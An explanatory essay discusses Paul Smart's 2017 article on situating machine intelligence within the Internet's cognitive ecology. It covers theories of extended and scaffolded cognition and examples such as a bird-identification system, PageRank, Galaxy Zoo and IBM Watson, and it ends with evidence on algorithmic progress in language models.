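# Paul Smart's "Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet"

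## The question Smart asked and the theories of mind he used

*Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* (2017) is a philosophical article by Paul Smart, a researcher in electronics and computer science at the University of Southampton. The journal *Minds and Machines* published it online on 3 January 2017 and in print that June. By then, philosophers had spent some years studying what the Internet does for human minds. Smart thought they had almost entirely neglected the same question about machines, and that the Internet might matter at least as much for them.

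The "cognitive ecology" of the title means the surroundings in which thinking develops and operates, including tools and other people. Smart takes the idea from work on human thinking, including that of the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins, who held that understanding thinking requires studying the environments where it happens. For a machine connected to the Internet, people create most of those surroundings.

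Smart wrote the article as part of SOCIAM, a publicly funded project of the universities of Southampton, Oxford and Edinburgh that studied "social machines", online systems such as Wikipedia whose users create and edit the content. This probably explains why nearly all his examples involve crowds of people. He uses "Internet" broadly, for everything that runs on the Internet's protocols: the Web, email, peer-to-peer networks, and the Internet of Things (everyday objects with a network connection), though most of his examples are websites.

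To answer his question, Smart borrows four theories of human thinking: extended, embedded, scaffolded and embodied cognition. All four belong to situated cognition, a family of views on which factors outside the brain explain much of how people think.

### Otto's notebook

Extended cognition is the view that things outside the body can be part of the machinery of a person's thinking. Its best-known statement is *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which begins with the computer game Tetris. A player has to judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Turning the shape in the mind takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen takes about 100, plus about 200 to select the button, and players do this partly to find out whether the shape fits. *The Extended Mind* then imagines a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the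 computer does. Most people would call the implant's work part of the player's thinking. The paper argues that the computer's work should count too, because the only difference is where it happens.

Clark and Chalmers conclude that when a part of the world does a job we would readily count as thinking if it happened inside the head, that part of the world is part of the thinking. Philosophers now call this the parity principle.

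Their most famous case extends the principle from processes to beliefs. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

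Such a theory could easily count every phone book and library as part of someone's mind, so Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook a good candidate. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. He can easily get the information in it. He automatically accepts what he reads there. He also consciously accepted each entry at some time in the past, though they are unsure whether this fourth condition is necessary.

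Two of their closing remarks bear directly on Smart's paper. They thought in 1998 that the Internet would probably fail several of these conditions unless a person was unusually reliant on computers and trusting of them. They also thought that other people could in principle be parts of one's mind, and they cite a newspaper report about the basketball coach John Wooden, who seldom remembered names and whose wife remembered them for him.

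### Being a part and having an influence

In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), the philosopher Robert Rupert replied with a more cautious view, called embedded cognition. On this view, thinking depends very heavily on outside things, but those things are not part of it. For example, a man who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other living thing in the room, can glance round for something that moves. This is far easier than building a detailed mental picture of the room and comparing each object in it with his memory of the friend. The room has simplified his problem, but he still does all the thinking himself.

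Rupert first rejects a common argument for the extended view, which holds that the surroundings of thinking must be part of it because we cannot fully understand thinking without them. Nobody can fully understand the German invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, yet that economy was not part of the invasion. Overall, he argues that cognitive science would lose much of its explanatory power by adopting the extended view, or at best would needlessly redescribe results that a more conservative theory can already explain. If both views explain the evidence equally well, he says, we should keep the one that requires less change to existing theory.

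The embedded and extended views disagree about what *realizes* a process, meaning which physical machinery carries it out rather than merely influences it. The philosopher Michael Wheeler gives the example of someone solving a jigsaw puzzle by picking up the pieces and moving them around. On the embedded view, the pieces help the person think, while on the extended view they are part of the machinery that carries out the thinking, in the same sense as the active parts of the brain.

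It is hard to think of an experiment that would decide between these descriptions. Both views predict that the solver does worse without the pieces. Clark and Chalmers appeal to this drop in performance, but by itself it shows only that the solver depends on the pieces, which Rupert grants. Their more useful test is whether the outside thing and the thinker affect each other while the process runs, or whether the outside thing is only a distant cause. A person who answers a question during a computer's calculation easily passes this test, but someone who wrote a web page ten years ago that the computer now reads does not. The page itself might still pass, just as Otto's notebook guides him today even if he wrote down the museum's address long ago.

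Smart declines to settle the dispute between the extended and embedded views. Following Clark, he treats them as two perspectives, each of which brings out features that the other hides. Rupert would not accept this, since he presents them as competing explanations. Smart's practice is closer to Rupert's than his stated policy suggests, because he later says that particular systems fit one description and not the other, which requires a real difference between the two.

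Rupert's objections do not transfer to machines without some work. He confines them to subjects that do not contain more than one mind, so a machine with people among its parts lies outside what he set out to refute. (His abbreviation for embedded cognition, HEMC, is also, confusingly, Smart's abbreviation for human-extended machine cognition, the idea that people can be part of the machinery that realizes a machine's thinking.)

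### Temporary support, and the body

Smart uses "scaffolded cognition" to mean thinking that relies on outside support to develop but can later do without it. The idea goes back to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied how help from other people shapes a child's development. For example, an adult steadies an infant through its first steps, and months later the child walks alone. A scaffold differs from Otto's notebook because Otto will always need the notebook.

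Sterelny (2010), in *Minds*, uses "scaffolding" more broadly than Smart does. He applies it to environmental support in general, including the tools that people make and keep using, and treats the extended mind as a limiting case of it. The notebook is a scaffold in Sterelny's sense but not in Smart's. Smart's narrower sense is useful for his purposes because it picks out help that changes the thinker and is then no longer used, so the scaffold is not part of what realizes the finished ability.

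On the embodied view, the body and its actions shape thinking and are sometimes part of it. For example, someone who counts on their fingers during a hard sum uses them as short-term memory.

This theory is the hardest of the four to apply to a program on the Internet, which has no obvious body. Smart draws on writers who describe humanity and its networks as one vast intelligent system, a "global brain", and suggests that cameras, sensors and perhaps people could be literal parts of its body. He thinks the case would be most convincing where a machine controls what it senses, for example by moving its sensors or by recruiting people to turn photographs into a form it can process. He offers this mostly as a subject for future research, and his argument relies on it much less than on the other three theories.

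### The Web-extended mind turned round

Before turning to machines, Smart considered whether the Web could extend people's minds. In *Cognitive Extension and the Web* (2009), Smart, Engelbrecht and colleagues asked whether the Web met the conditions that Otto's notebook satisfies. Availability was not a great obstacle, since people already carried phones and pocket computers as Otto carries his notebook. Trust was more doubtful, because anyone can post on the Web and some people have reasons to deceive. But people often fail to check what they see, as stage magicians know, so they might accept what they found on the Web automatically, whether or not it deserved their trust. The fourth condition, that the user has accepted the information in the past, seemed achievable for material that users had uploaded themselves. The Web fell short mainly on accessibility, because its pages, and the devices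 people read them on, did not deliver information quickly and smoothly enough to guide action as memory does.

Three years later, Smart (2012) argued in *The Web‐Extended Mind* that the Web's technology and information can sometimes be part of the machinery that realizes human mental states and processes. He did not think the Web of that time was well suited to this role. Accessibility was again a large part of the problem, because a reader who wants one fact usually has to spend time and effort searching a long page for it. He had more hope for new kinds of display and ways of representing information. He also argued that the habits people form around a technology may matter as much as its design.

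Smart continued the argument in a companion review, *Extended Cognition and the Internet* (2017), which came out eleven days after the article on machine intelligence. In it he takes up the philosopher David Ludwig's objection that ordinary web pages are accessible enough, since anyone can find Charles Darwin's date of birth at the top of his Wikipedia page. Smart answers that editors may move the date and that different devices lay out the page differently. He prefers the example of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which gave him the date almost at once when he asked. On the trust condition, he reports Clark's view that Google searches fail because people weigh up what they find. Smart says that whether people really do this is partly a matter for experiment.

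Smart considers whether a database on the other side of the planet could be part of someone's mind. He imagines that surgeons remove a person's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, keep it alive in a jar far away, and reconnect it over the Internet. If it kept doing its old job, it is hard to see why we should stop counting it as part of the person's mind. Distance alone, then, does not prevent something from being part of a mind, and the same reasoning would apply to people who are thousands of miles from a machine that uses their answers.

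In the Web-extended mind, a person is at the centre and the Web supplies the extra parts. In the article on machine intelligence, Smart puts a machine at the centre and asks whether people supply the extra parts, a reversal he calls a "mental flip". Clark and Chalmers had already allowed that one person can be part of another's mind, so the new element is the machine at the centre. Putting a machine there was still unusual in 2021, when Smart, Hall and Boniface wrote in *Extended Computation* that arguments about the extended mind typically concern human beings.

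Smart does not, however, apply to machines the conditions he had applied in detail to the Web. He comes closest in a footnote, where he considers whether people online would be willing to take part in a machine's processing and whether they could respond at the right moment. This leaves a gap, because Clark and Chalmers wrote their conditions for someone who can trust or doubt a notebook. The conditions could be roughly adapted to machines, for example by saying that a program "trusts" a human answer if it uses the answer without checking it, but Smart does not do this.

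### What the article takes for granted

Smart assumes from the start that at least some of what machines do is genuinely cognitive. In a footnote, he supports this by pointing out that researchers already build and discuss "cognitive computing systems". That shows how engineers talk, and a sceptic about machine thinking could accept it without changing their mind. Later he defends the label for one system, a program that classifies galaxies, by arguing that we call the same task cognitive when people do it.

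The claims depend to different degrees on the assumption that machines think. If machines do not think, people cannot be parts of a machine's thinking, and the claim about extension fails. The claims that people make a machine's problems easier, or train it, still hold if "thinking" is replaced with "processing".

Smart also acknowledges leaving out several related theories. Enactive cognition is the view that thinking arises from a creature's active dealings with its world, and grounded cognition is the view that concepts are tied to perception and action. Collective or distributed cognition is the view that a group can itself think, which Hutchins applied to the team that navigates a large ship. Omitting collective cognition matters most here, because when a program and a thousand volunteers solve a problem together, one could say that the volunteers extend the machine, or equally that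 the whole group is thinking and the machine is one member of it. Smart needs a reason to put the machine at the centre, and leaving out collective cognition lets him avoid comparing the two descriptions.

The article is a conceptual analysis, and Smart ran no experiments for it. He takes systems that other people built and asks which theory of mind best describes each one. The evidence about how those systems worked, and how much their human contributors added, therefore has to come from the people who built and tested them.

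## Bird identification and search ranking: are people parts of the machine?

Smart's boldest claim is that human-extended machine cognition (HEMC) is possible, which means that people can be part of what realizes a machine's thinking. In the 2017 article, Smart defines HEMC as extended cognition centred on an artificial system, whose information-processing loops extend beyond the machine to include contributions from one or more people. The definition does not require the Internet, but the Internet gives a machine access to an enormous number of people. Smart also expects mixing human and machine processing to be useful. If human intelligence depends on combining brains with tools that work differently from brains, a machine restricted to one kind of processing may be at a disadvantage.

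The 2017 article does not work through an example of HEMC in detail. Smart did that in a follow-up, *Human-Extended Machine Cognition* (2018).

### Three conditions

Smart counts a system as HEMC when it meets three conditions. The process must be one we are prepared to call cognitive. People and technology must realize it together. Control must lie mainly with the technology, because otherwise the technology would be extending the people.

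Smart decides whether a process is cognitive by adapting the parity principle that Clark and Chalmers used for Otto's notebook. If we would call a machine's process cognitive had it happened inside a person's head, we should call it cognitive in the machine. He does not offer this test as a definition of the cognitive, and he admits it may give no clear answer for processes very unlike anything a brain does.

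For the condition about realization, Smart imagines a computer system that passes one of its subroutines to a person, who takes as long as the computer would have and returns the same output. If the system had used a back-up processor instead, we would count the processor as part of the machinery. The person does the same job, so he thinks we should count the person too.

The control condition comes from the human case. Someone who writes an academic paper with the help of notes and a computer still gets the credit for it, partly because they brought those resources together. In HEMC, the machine must likewise do most of the setting up, monitoring and maintaining of the loops that bring people in.

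### How the bird guide works

Smart's main example is a system for identifying birds, which Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014) described in *The Ignorant Led by the Blind*. The title refers to how the system divides the work between people and a computer. Most people (the ignorant) can see that a bird has a yellow belly but cannot name the species. A computer (the blind) can store the features of hundreds of species, but in 2014 it was poor at detecting them.

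The system uses 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, had marked 15 body parts in each photograph and recorded 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wing is brown. The system learned from these answers how ordinary people describe each species, including the mistakes people make.

Identifying a new photograph then takes four steps, which repeat:

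1. The program locates the parts of the bird and estimates how probable each of the 200 species is.
2. It selects the question that should help most.
3. The user answers, for example by clicking on the bird's head or choosing the colour of its tail.
4. The program revises its probabilities.

The revision multiplies the probability of each species by the chance that people would give the user's answer about it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, the program might give one species a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4 before the user reports a yellow belly. If people report a yellow belly for 20% of photographs of the first species and 80% of the second, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, which rescale to about 0.27 and 0.73.

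To select a question, the program first measures its uncertainty as entropy, $H = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$, where $p(c)$ is the probability of species $c$. Four equally likely species give an entropy of 2 bits. A question's value is how much its answer should reduce the entropy on average. If a reliable answer splits the four species into two and two, 1 bit of uncertainty always remains, so the question yields 1 bit. If it splits them into one and three, no uncertainty remains a quarter of the time, and $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits remain otherwise. That averages about 1.19 bits, so the question yields only about 0.81 bits.

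Some questions also take longer to answer, so the program divides the expected gain by the expected number of seconds. A question expected to yield 0.81 bits in 5 seconds therefore ranks above one expected to yield 1 bit in 10 seconds.

Branson and colleagues found that each of these features helped. With random questions, the system needed an average of 42.27 seconds of human time to identify the right species. Choosing questions by information alone reduced this to 32.52 seconds, and choosing them by information per second reduced it to 20.53. Without computer vision, the last method took 76.66 seconds. About eight perfectly reliable yes-or-no answers would be enough to pick out one species in 200, but people disagree about details such as whether a feather is brown or buff. A version that treated every answer as certain never got much above 20% accuracy, because a single inconsistent answer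 permanently ruled out the right species.

The times come from simulations in which the program looked up answers that workers had already given, and the simulated user always stopped when the right species came top. Real users did less well. In a live study with 27 people, the 20 with no experience of birdwatching or of the system took 73.7 seconds on average and were right 54% of the time. Many stopped at a similar but wrong species, an easy mistake with sparrows. The computer vision was only about 30% accurate by itself during that study, so the users probably contributed a good deal to the accuracy. The team later raised the vision system's own accuracy to about 56%.

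### Does the guide meet the conditions?

Smart thinks that people who help a machine identify birds are part of the machine. A person who identified birds without help would be performing a cognitive task, so the machine's task is cognitive too. If an automated web service gave the same answers as the users, we would count the service as part of the machinery, so we should count the users. He also argues that the technology is in control, because it selects which questions to ask, and when, based on its results so far. Smart adds that when the computer vision system's confidence is high enough, the machine does not recruit anyone.

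The argument about control is the weakest of these. In Branson and colleagues' system, the user supplies the photograph, compares the suggested species with example pictures, and decides when to stop. Even when the vision system is right immediately, the user has to confirm the result. The user is also the one who wants to know what the bird is. It seems at least as natural to say that the system extends the user's mind, which is the ordinary kind of extended cognition that Smart meant to reverse.

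The machine would more plausibly be in control if it sent its questions to strangers who had no interest in the answer. Smart describes a hypothetical system of this kind for mapping craters on Mars. Volunteers view pieces of satellite photographs, five per second, while electrodes record their brain responses to craters. A program cuts up the photographs, collects the recordings, and combines them with its own analysis. The volunteers do not choose the pictures or decide when the job is finished, and they do not have to give an answer.

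A later program, described in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2015), identified the same 200 species with 92.3% accuracy, close to the level of human experts, without asking a user anything. It learned from pictures on the Web and used none of the labels that came with the bird collection. People had still contributed, but before the program ran. Researchers continued to study interactive systems for other reasons. In *Interactive Classification by Asking Informative Questions* (2019), people looked at a photograph of a bird, typed a description and answered the program's questions. Fewer than three rounds of interaction raised its accuracy from 20% to 45%. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) turned the workers' old annotations into part of a test with 824,104 questions for models that process both pictures and text, so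 machines now answer the kind of question that the bird guide needed people to answer.

Smart claims only that people are sometimes parts of a machine, so none of this refutes him. But it does mean the same task can involve people as parts in one year and not in another.

### PageRank and the people who make links

Smart contrasts HEMC with cases he calls embedded, where a machine depends on people who are not parts of it. His best-known example is PageRank, the method of ranking web pages behind Google's search engine. *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) presented Google as a prototype that covered at least 24 million pages and made heavy use of the links between them. Google says in its guide to its ranking systems that PageRank has changed a lot since then but is still one of its core systems.

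PageRank treats a link as a sign that a page is worth visiting, and gives more weight to links from pages that themselves score highly. In one standard form, the score of page $p$ is

$$PR(p) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{q \to p}\frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pages, the sum covers every page $q$ that links to $p$, and $L(q)$ is the number of links on $q$. The damping factor $d$ is usually 0.85. Boldi, Vigna and Santini explain the formula in *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor* by imagining someone who wanders the Web. At each step, this person follows a random link with probability $d$ and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time this person spends there in the long run.

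For example, a Web might have three pages, where A and B link to C, and C links to A. Nothing links to B, so its score is $0.15/3 = 0.05$. The score of C is $0.05 + 0.85 \times (PR(A) + 0.05)$, and the score of A is $0.05 + 0.85 \times PR(C)$. Solving these together gives about 0.46 for A and 0.49 for C, so C ranks first. If the person who wrote B links to A instead, A rises to 0.49 and C falls to 0.46, so A ranks first even though the algorithm is the same.

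The person who wrote B has changed the result without taking part in the calculation. Smart says that people who make links enrich the machine's surroundings and so give it an easier problem to solve. He says the same about the recommendations on Amazon. The company records what people buy and recommends products on that basis, which avoids the very hard task of analysing each product to work out how similar they are. Most of these shoppers and authors do not intend to help a machine.

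### Where the line falls

Smart's thought experiment about the back-up processor does not distinguish the bird guide from PageRank. Suppose a program, rather than human authors, judged which pages deserved links, and PageRank used its judgements. We would probably count that program as part of the search engine. If doing the same job is enough to make someone part of the search engine, the human authors should count too.

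Bird identification and search ranking differ on Clark and Chalmers's test of whether the outside part and the thinker affect each other while the process runs. The bird guide selects its next question based on the last answer, whereas PageRank uses existing links without changing them.

On Smart's view, the bird guide's user is part of the machine because the user answers questions while the program is running. The Mechanical Turk workers who taught the program how people describe birds are only an influence, since they had finished long before. In the simulations, a file of old answers replaced the live user, yet the program selected questions and revised its probabilities just as it would have with a person. So we cannot tell from the program's behavior alone whether a person is part of the machine, and we have to know what is connected to it.

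Some cases are harder to classify. A shopper who buys a book, sees new recommendations and buys another affects the system and is affected by it, though the system never asks a question. If the recommendations change within seconds, this looks more like the bird guide than like an old link on a web page. The distinction between a part and an influence is therefore useful but probably a matter of degree, and Smart's examples are easy to classify partly because they differ so much.

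### Objections to thinking machines with human parts

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that cognition requires "nonderived content". The word "bird" refers to birds only because English speakers use it that way, so its meaning derives from them. A thought about a bird does not seem to need such a convention. Adams and Aizawa think that only processes in brains happen to have nonderived content. If so, the symbols in an ordinary computer have only derived meanings, and the computer is not thinking.

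Smart replies that some computers, especially those organized more like brains, might be able to have nonderived content. He also replies that if only some of the representations in a thinking system need nonderived content, HEMC may meet the requirement even if an ordinary computer can't, because some of its representations are in people's brains. The second reply is ingenious, but it also helps the critic. If the only nonderived content in the system is in the user's head, there is a good case that the user is doing the thinking and the machine is a tool.

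Itiel Dror and Stevan Harnad, who both worked at Smart's university, object for a different reason. In *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology* (2008), they hold that cognition is always a mental state, meaning one that is felt. In their view, technology can help people think, but it does not think itself. They find a mind that spreads across people and their devices about as plausible as a government with a "distributed migraine headache". They make an exception for a robot that could pass the Turing Test, which they believe would almost certainly have mental states. Even then, the robot's tools would not be part of its mind, and several such robots working together would still be separate thinkers.

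Dror and Harnad would reject the bird guide example for two reasons. They think the program is not a thinker, and that if it were, its user would be another thinker supplying it with information. Smart cites an earlier statement of their position as an example of the view that only brains realize human thought, but he does not answer it at length. He assumes that things other than brains can think, and relies on his parity principle to guard against prejudice in favour of biology. This will not persuade someone who thinks that cognition has to be felt. When we imagine the machine's process inside a person's head, we imagine it in a conscious being, and Dror and Harnad think the machine is not conscious.

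A third objection is that two things can affect each other closely without one being part of the other. Dror and Harnad give the example of a toaster and a slice of bread, which we could describe as one system in a state of toasting without learning anything useful about either. Smart's best answer is that his argument relies on the job people do as well as on their connection to the machine. The user of the bird guide does some of the work of identifying the bird, unlike the slice of bread, which the toaster works on. Branson and colleagues also built versions in which software detected the birds' attributes, so either a person or a program could do that job.

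But this answer needs a limit. Tax software chooses its questions based on earlier answers, then does a calculation that we would call cognitive if an accountant did it in their head. Few people would conclude that a taxpayer who types in a salary is part of the software's mind. The taxpayer seems only to supply an input, while the birdwatcher has to look at a picture and judge what it shows. Smart's conditions set no minimum for how much of this work a person must do to count as part of the machine.

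Smart considers control the most problematic of his conditions. He suggests looking at which components direct the flow of information, and perhaps at which do most of the processing. These may not be the same components, and in the bird guide the user and the program each direct some of the flow. Hutchins, who prefers a decentralized view of cognition, has criticized Clark for keeping the brain at the centre of extended thinking. Smart responds to that debate by allowing a machine to be at the centre instead, but the bird guide may have no single centre.

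### People as body parts and as labour

For the embodied case, Smart draws on "global brain" writers such as Francis Heylighen, who counts every person or device connected to the Web as part of the global brain's body, which helps it to sense and act. Smart gives the example of researchers who tracked influenza by counting relevant Google searches, so that people with symptoms worked rather like sense organs. But people are already members of the global brain, so they do not extend a separate machine, and calling them body parts does not show that any machine thinks with their help. The idea is more a suggestive comparison than additional support for HEMC.

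At the end of the article, Smart raises ethical problems that arise if people can be components of a machine, but he doesn't try to solve them. He asks whether machines that think with human help would control people the way factory machines did in the industrial era. He also worries that people might become part of a process they would consider unethical, and that technology companies profit from unpaid "digital labour".

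These worries do not affect all of Smart's examples equally. The person using the bird guide has chosen to use it, gets an answer and can stop at any time. No one directs the people whose links PageRank uses, but most of them never agreed to help a search engine and may not know that they do. The worry about factories applies most to systems like the imagined crater mapper, where a program decides what people look at and how fast. Those systems also best meet Smart's condition about control, so the clearest cases of HEMC are likely to be the ones that give people the least say.

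## Galaxy Zoo and IBM Watson: does the environment make the machine intelligent?

People can also help a machine by teaching it. Smart's main example is Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers sort photographs of galaxies by shape. Astronomers use the shapes to study how galaxies formed, but the Sloan Digital Sky Survey had photographed far more galaxies than they could look at themselves. A program could sort them by colour, because spiral galaxies tend to be bluer than elliptical ones. But colour depends on a galaxy's history of forming stars, so sorting by colour tends to miss unusual cases, such as elliptical galaxies that are still forming stars, and people had to find those by eye.

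In *Galaxy Zoo*, Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2008) report that volunteers read a short tutorial and had to classify more than 11 of 15 test galaxies correctly. The site then showed them galaxies chosen at random, and for each one they clicked one of six buttons: elliptical, clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, other spiral, merger, or "star or don't know". About 100,000 people made more than 40 million classifications of nearly 900,000 objects.

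To combine the votes, a program first gave every volunteer the same weight. It then raised the weight of those who tended to agree with the others, recalculated the results, and repeated this until the weights settled. Lintott and colleagues point out that this method has a weakness, since people can agree on a wrong answer.

In a follow-up project, volunteers recorded more detail, such as how many arms a spiral galaxy has and how tightly they wind. The volunteers made more than 16 million classifications of 304,122 galaxies, as Willett, Lintott and Bamford (2013) report in *Galaxy Zoo 2*, and at least 90% of the classifications agreed with those of professional astronomers.

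### Training a network on the votes

In December 2013, Galaxy Zoo opened a competition to predict these votes. Entrants received 61,578 images, with the share of volunteers who had chosen each of 37 possible answers, and had to predict the shares for another 79,975 images. *Rotation-invariant convolutional neural networks for galaxy morphology prediction* (Dieleman, Willett and Dambre, 2015) describes the program that finished first of 326.

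The program is a convolutional neural network, which detects small visual patterns, such as curved edges, and combines them into larger ones. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to bring its predictions closer to the volunteers' votes. This network had about 42 million parameters and only about 55,000 images to learn from, so it could easily have memorized the images instead of learning what galaxies look like. Part of Dieleman's solution relied on the fact that a galaxy has no right way up. The program randomly rotated, flipped, shifted and resized each image before every use, so the network never received exactly the same picture twice. The network also processed 16 views of each galaxy in different orientations before giving an answer.

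To measure accuracy, Dieleman and colleagues compared the network's preferred answer with the volunteers' most popular one. They also measured how far the volunteers agreed with each other, using

$$a = 1 - \frac{H}{\log n}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the votes and $n$ is the number of possible answers. A unanimous vote gives 1 and an even split gives 0. On a yes-or-no question, a split of 90% to 10% gives about 0.53.

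On images where the volunteers agreed strongly, the network matched their answers more than 99% of the time for most questions. Across all the test images, it matched them only about 88% of the time on whether a galaxy was smooth or had features such as a disk, and about 73% of the time on the number of spiral arms. It never predicted four arms, although the volunteers chose that answer for 21 of the test galaxies.

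These figures measure agreement with the volunteers, who were sometimes wrong. In the original project, they reported 2.5% more anticlockwise spirals than clockwise ones. They still reported more anticlockwise spirals when the site showed them mirror images, so the difference came from human vision. Volunteers also tended to classify galaxies as "disturbed" when faulty pixels in the survey's camera had left black lines across the pictures, probably because the button for that answer seemed to have a similar line on it. The network learned to detect the lines and give the same wrong answer.

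### Teachers, parts, or both

Smart calls this a genuine case of scaffolded cognition, because the volunteers helped develop an ability that the network can now use without them.

The comparison with an infant learning to walk is good but not exact. An adult adjusts the help to how the child is doing, whereas the volunteers had classified their galaxies before the network existed, so they were more like textbook writers. The network still needs some help. Dieleman and colleagues suggest using it for the images it can classify with high confidence and sending the rest to experts. They also advise care in applying it to more distant galaxies, which may look different from those it was trained on. New telescopes may therefore require new human labels.

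In his 2018 article, Smart uses the same project, Galaxy Zoo, to argue that people can be parts of a machine. He applies the same reasoning as in the back-up processor example, but imagines software taking over the volunteers' work.

Both of Smart's claims can be true because they concern different processes. When a volunteer clicked "spiral", the click was a step in classifying that galaxy, so the volunteers were arguably part of the original system. Years later, their stored votes helped to train a network that classified other galaxies, so they were arguably also that network's teachers.

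Galaxy Zoo is a doubtful example of human-extended machine cognition (HEMC), which requires the technology to be mainly in control. The original site picked galaxies at random and counted votes, and the astronomers had designed it to answer their own questions. Smart uses it only to show that people and technology can carry out a process together. The system Dieleman and colleagues propose is a better candidate, because the program would decide which images a person needed to examine. People would first train the machine and later become parts of it.

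In Galaxy Zoo, the learning program did not choose its training examples. Smart contrasts this with Herd It, an online game that Barrington, Turnbull and Lanckriet described in 2012. Groups of players attached descriptive words to pieces of music, and a program learned from their answers to label music by itself. The program also chose which music the players heard, so that it would collect the labels most likely to improve it. Computer scientists call this active learning. If the program did badly on jazz, it might collect more examples of jazz, according to UC San Diego's *"Game-powered machine learning" opens door to Google for music*.

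Herd It resembles the bird guide, which also chose its questions to get the most useful answers. The bird guide used the answers to identify one bird, while Herd It used them to improve at labelling music in general. While the program was learning, the players' answers affected its next request, and its requests affected what they did, so there is a reasonable case that the players were parts of the learning process. They were not parts of the labelling that the finished program did later. Whether someone is a part or a scaffold can therefore depend on which of a machine's activities we consider.

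### Watson and the online niche

Smart's boldest suggestion is that the environment explains much of the progress in machine intelligence. He illustrates it with IBM Watson, a question-answering system that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson drew on online encyclopedias, dictionaries, thesauri and similar resources, which large numbers of people had created, though not for Watson. Yet at root, Smart says, Watson is the same kind of symbol-manipulating device that philosophers have long discussed. Its surroundings had "arguably" changed more than the technology.

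Smart then suggests more generally that "perhaps what is really required" is an environment in which machines can thrive, rather than a radical change in machine learning or a breakthrough in understanding how intelligence works. He doesn't predict that methods will stay the same.

The suggestion relies on cognitive niche construction, which means changing one's surroundings in ways that make later thinking easier. Someone who leaves an umbrella by the front door does not have to remember it in the morning. Smart thinks people do something similar online when they edit Wikipedia, upload a video, search Google or buy something on Amazon, because each action leaves data that software can use.

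This differs from the umbrella case, where the person who changes the surroundings also benefits. In Smart's account, people build the niche and machines benefit too. The machines in his examples do little building, although Herd It's requests for particular labels come close to it.

The Watson example does not support the suggestion well. Every digital computer manipulates symbols, so if that is the standard, no improvement in software would count as new technology. Smart himself says that Watson showed growing sophistication in language processing, machine learning and reasoning. A fairer test would give Watson's reference works to a question-answering program from 1990. Smart makes no such comparison, and the older program seems unlikely to have come close to winning.

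The history of galaxy classification offers a better comparison. In 1995, astronomers compared experts' classifications of just over 800 galaxies, hoping to create a training set for neural networks. Dieleman had more than 70 times as many labelled images. This supports Smart, since neural networks already existed and the Internet supplied the labels they had lacked. But all 326 entrants in the competition had the same labels, so the labels cannot explain why one program did better than the others. Dieleman and colleagues say their way of handling rotation was essential to their result. They also credit the volunteers, faster computers and new training techniques with making automatic classification feasible.

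### The test since 2017

Large language models are a much bigger, more recent test of Smart's suggestion. They learn to predict and produce text by training on huge collections of writing, much of it from the Web. People wrote most of it for each other, and no company could have commissioned so much. Smart was therefore right about something important, at a time when his examples were mostly reference works and labelled data.

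Language models also fit Smart's idea of scaffolding better than Watson does, because Watson needed its reference works whenever it answered a question. A language model can answer without the text it learned from, although developers often add retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches passages for it to use.

However, the methods also changed. In June 2017, five months after Smart's article appeared online, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models since. Many earlier language models used a design called the LSTM, which processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer can connect words directly, however far apart they are, and process many at once during training.

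Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated how much such changes mattered. They compared training methods by the computing power each needs to reach the same performance, so a new method that needs a tenth as much as an old one is a tenfold gain. Earlier researchers had estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations. Most of the innovations gave less than a twofold gain. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was larger and grew as the models improved, from a factor of 7.9 at one level of performance to 29 at a better one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, to which the change from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352.

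Because these gains multiply, it makes sense to compare their logarithms:

$$\frac{\log 352}{\log 3360} \approx 0.72$$

By this measure, the transformer accounts for about 72% of the gain they could explain. The exact share is uncertain because their largest model had only 29 million parameters and they had to extrapolate a long way. Still, a gain of this size is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress needed only a better environment.

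One of the other gains partly supports Smart. Developers had been following advice to spend extra computing power mainly on larger models. Later research found that they should increase model size and training data equally, a change that Gundlach and colleagues estimate produced a 3.7-fold gain. This counts as an improvement in method, but it depended on having more data to train on.

Computing power probably mattered more than either the transformer or the rebalancing. In the earlier estimate that Gundlach and colleagues discuss, better algorithms account for about four orders of magnitude of progress over a decade, while the computing power that developers used grew by about seven orders of magnitude. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing power used to train the most compute-intensive models has recently grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets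 about 2.5-fold. Algorithms have become two to six times as efficient each year.

We cannot work out from these growth rates how much each contributed. A transformer needs text to learn from, but developers could have made far less use of that text without the transformer and much more computing power. The evidence fits the view that advanced machine intelligence depends on what people put online, but not the suggestion that a rich environment could replace new methods.

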